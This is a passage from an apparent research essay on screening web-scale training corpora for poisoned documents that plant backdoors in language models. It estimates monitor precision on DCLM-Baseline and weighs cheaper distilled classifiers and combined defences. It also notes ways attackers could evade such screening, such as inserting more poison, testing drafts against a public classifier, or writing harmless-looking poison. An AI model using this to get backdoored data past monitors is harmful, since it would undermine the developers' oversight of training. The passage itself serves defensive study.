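The last column of the table uses *t* = 40% and *f* = 2%, chosen to fit the results. The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but precision falls by almost half because *p* falls.

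In a web corpus, *p* is far lower. DCLM-Baseline holds about 3 billion documents. If 250 were poisoned and the monitor performed as in the formula, it would flag 100 of them along with about 60 million harmless ones. An investigator would have to read about 600,000 flagged documents, on average, to find one poisoned document. Checking a random sample of 100 documents, as Lamerton and Roger did, would be almost pointless, because the chance that it contained any poison would be about 1 in 120,000.

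The poison fraction can therefore matter for detection even if only the number of poisoned documents matters for the attack. If a developer doubles the amount of clean text, 250 poisoned documents may still be enough to plant a backdoor, but the monitor raises twice as many false alarms for each poisoned document it catches, which makes the attack harder to find.

Low precision is a smaller problem if the developer deletes every flagged document, because losing 2% of ordinary text does little harm. The defence then depends mainly on *t*, the share of poisoned documents that the monitor catches, and 40% is not much. It would reduce 250 poisoned documents to 150, and an attacker could make up the difference by getting 417 into the corpus instead. The monitor would have to catch 99% to multiply the attacker's work by 100.

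Running a large language model over billions of documents is also expensive. A developer could instead train a small model to imitate the monitor, as FineWeb-Edu's makers did with Llama. But if the small model became public, attackers could test their drafts against it.

Combining the defences would make screening more practical. Suppose source checks and snapshot comparisons narrowed the search to 3 million suspicious documents that included all 250 poisoned ones. The same monitor would then flag 100 poisoned documents and about 60,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged document in 600 would be poisoned. A team could examine the flagged documents by hand or with a stronger model. No one has tried this on a web corpus, and the estimate assumes that the first step misses no poisoned documents.

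This kind of monitoring also relies on a reader being able to recognise the poison. The conversations in Lamerton and Roger's data encouraged extreme acts, which made them much easier to spot than a polite falsehood about a printer. Lamerton and Roger caution that attackers may be able to craft training data that looks harmless and passes the monitoring.
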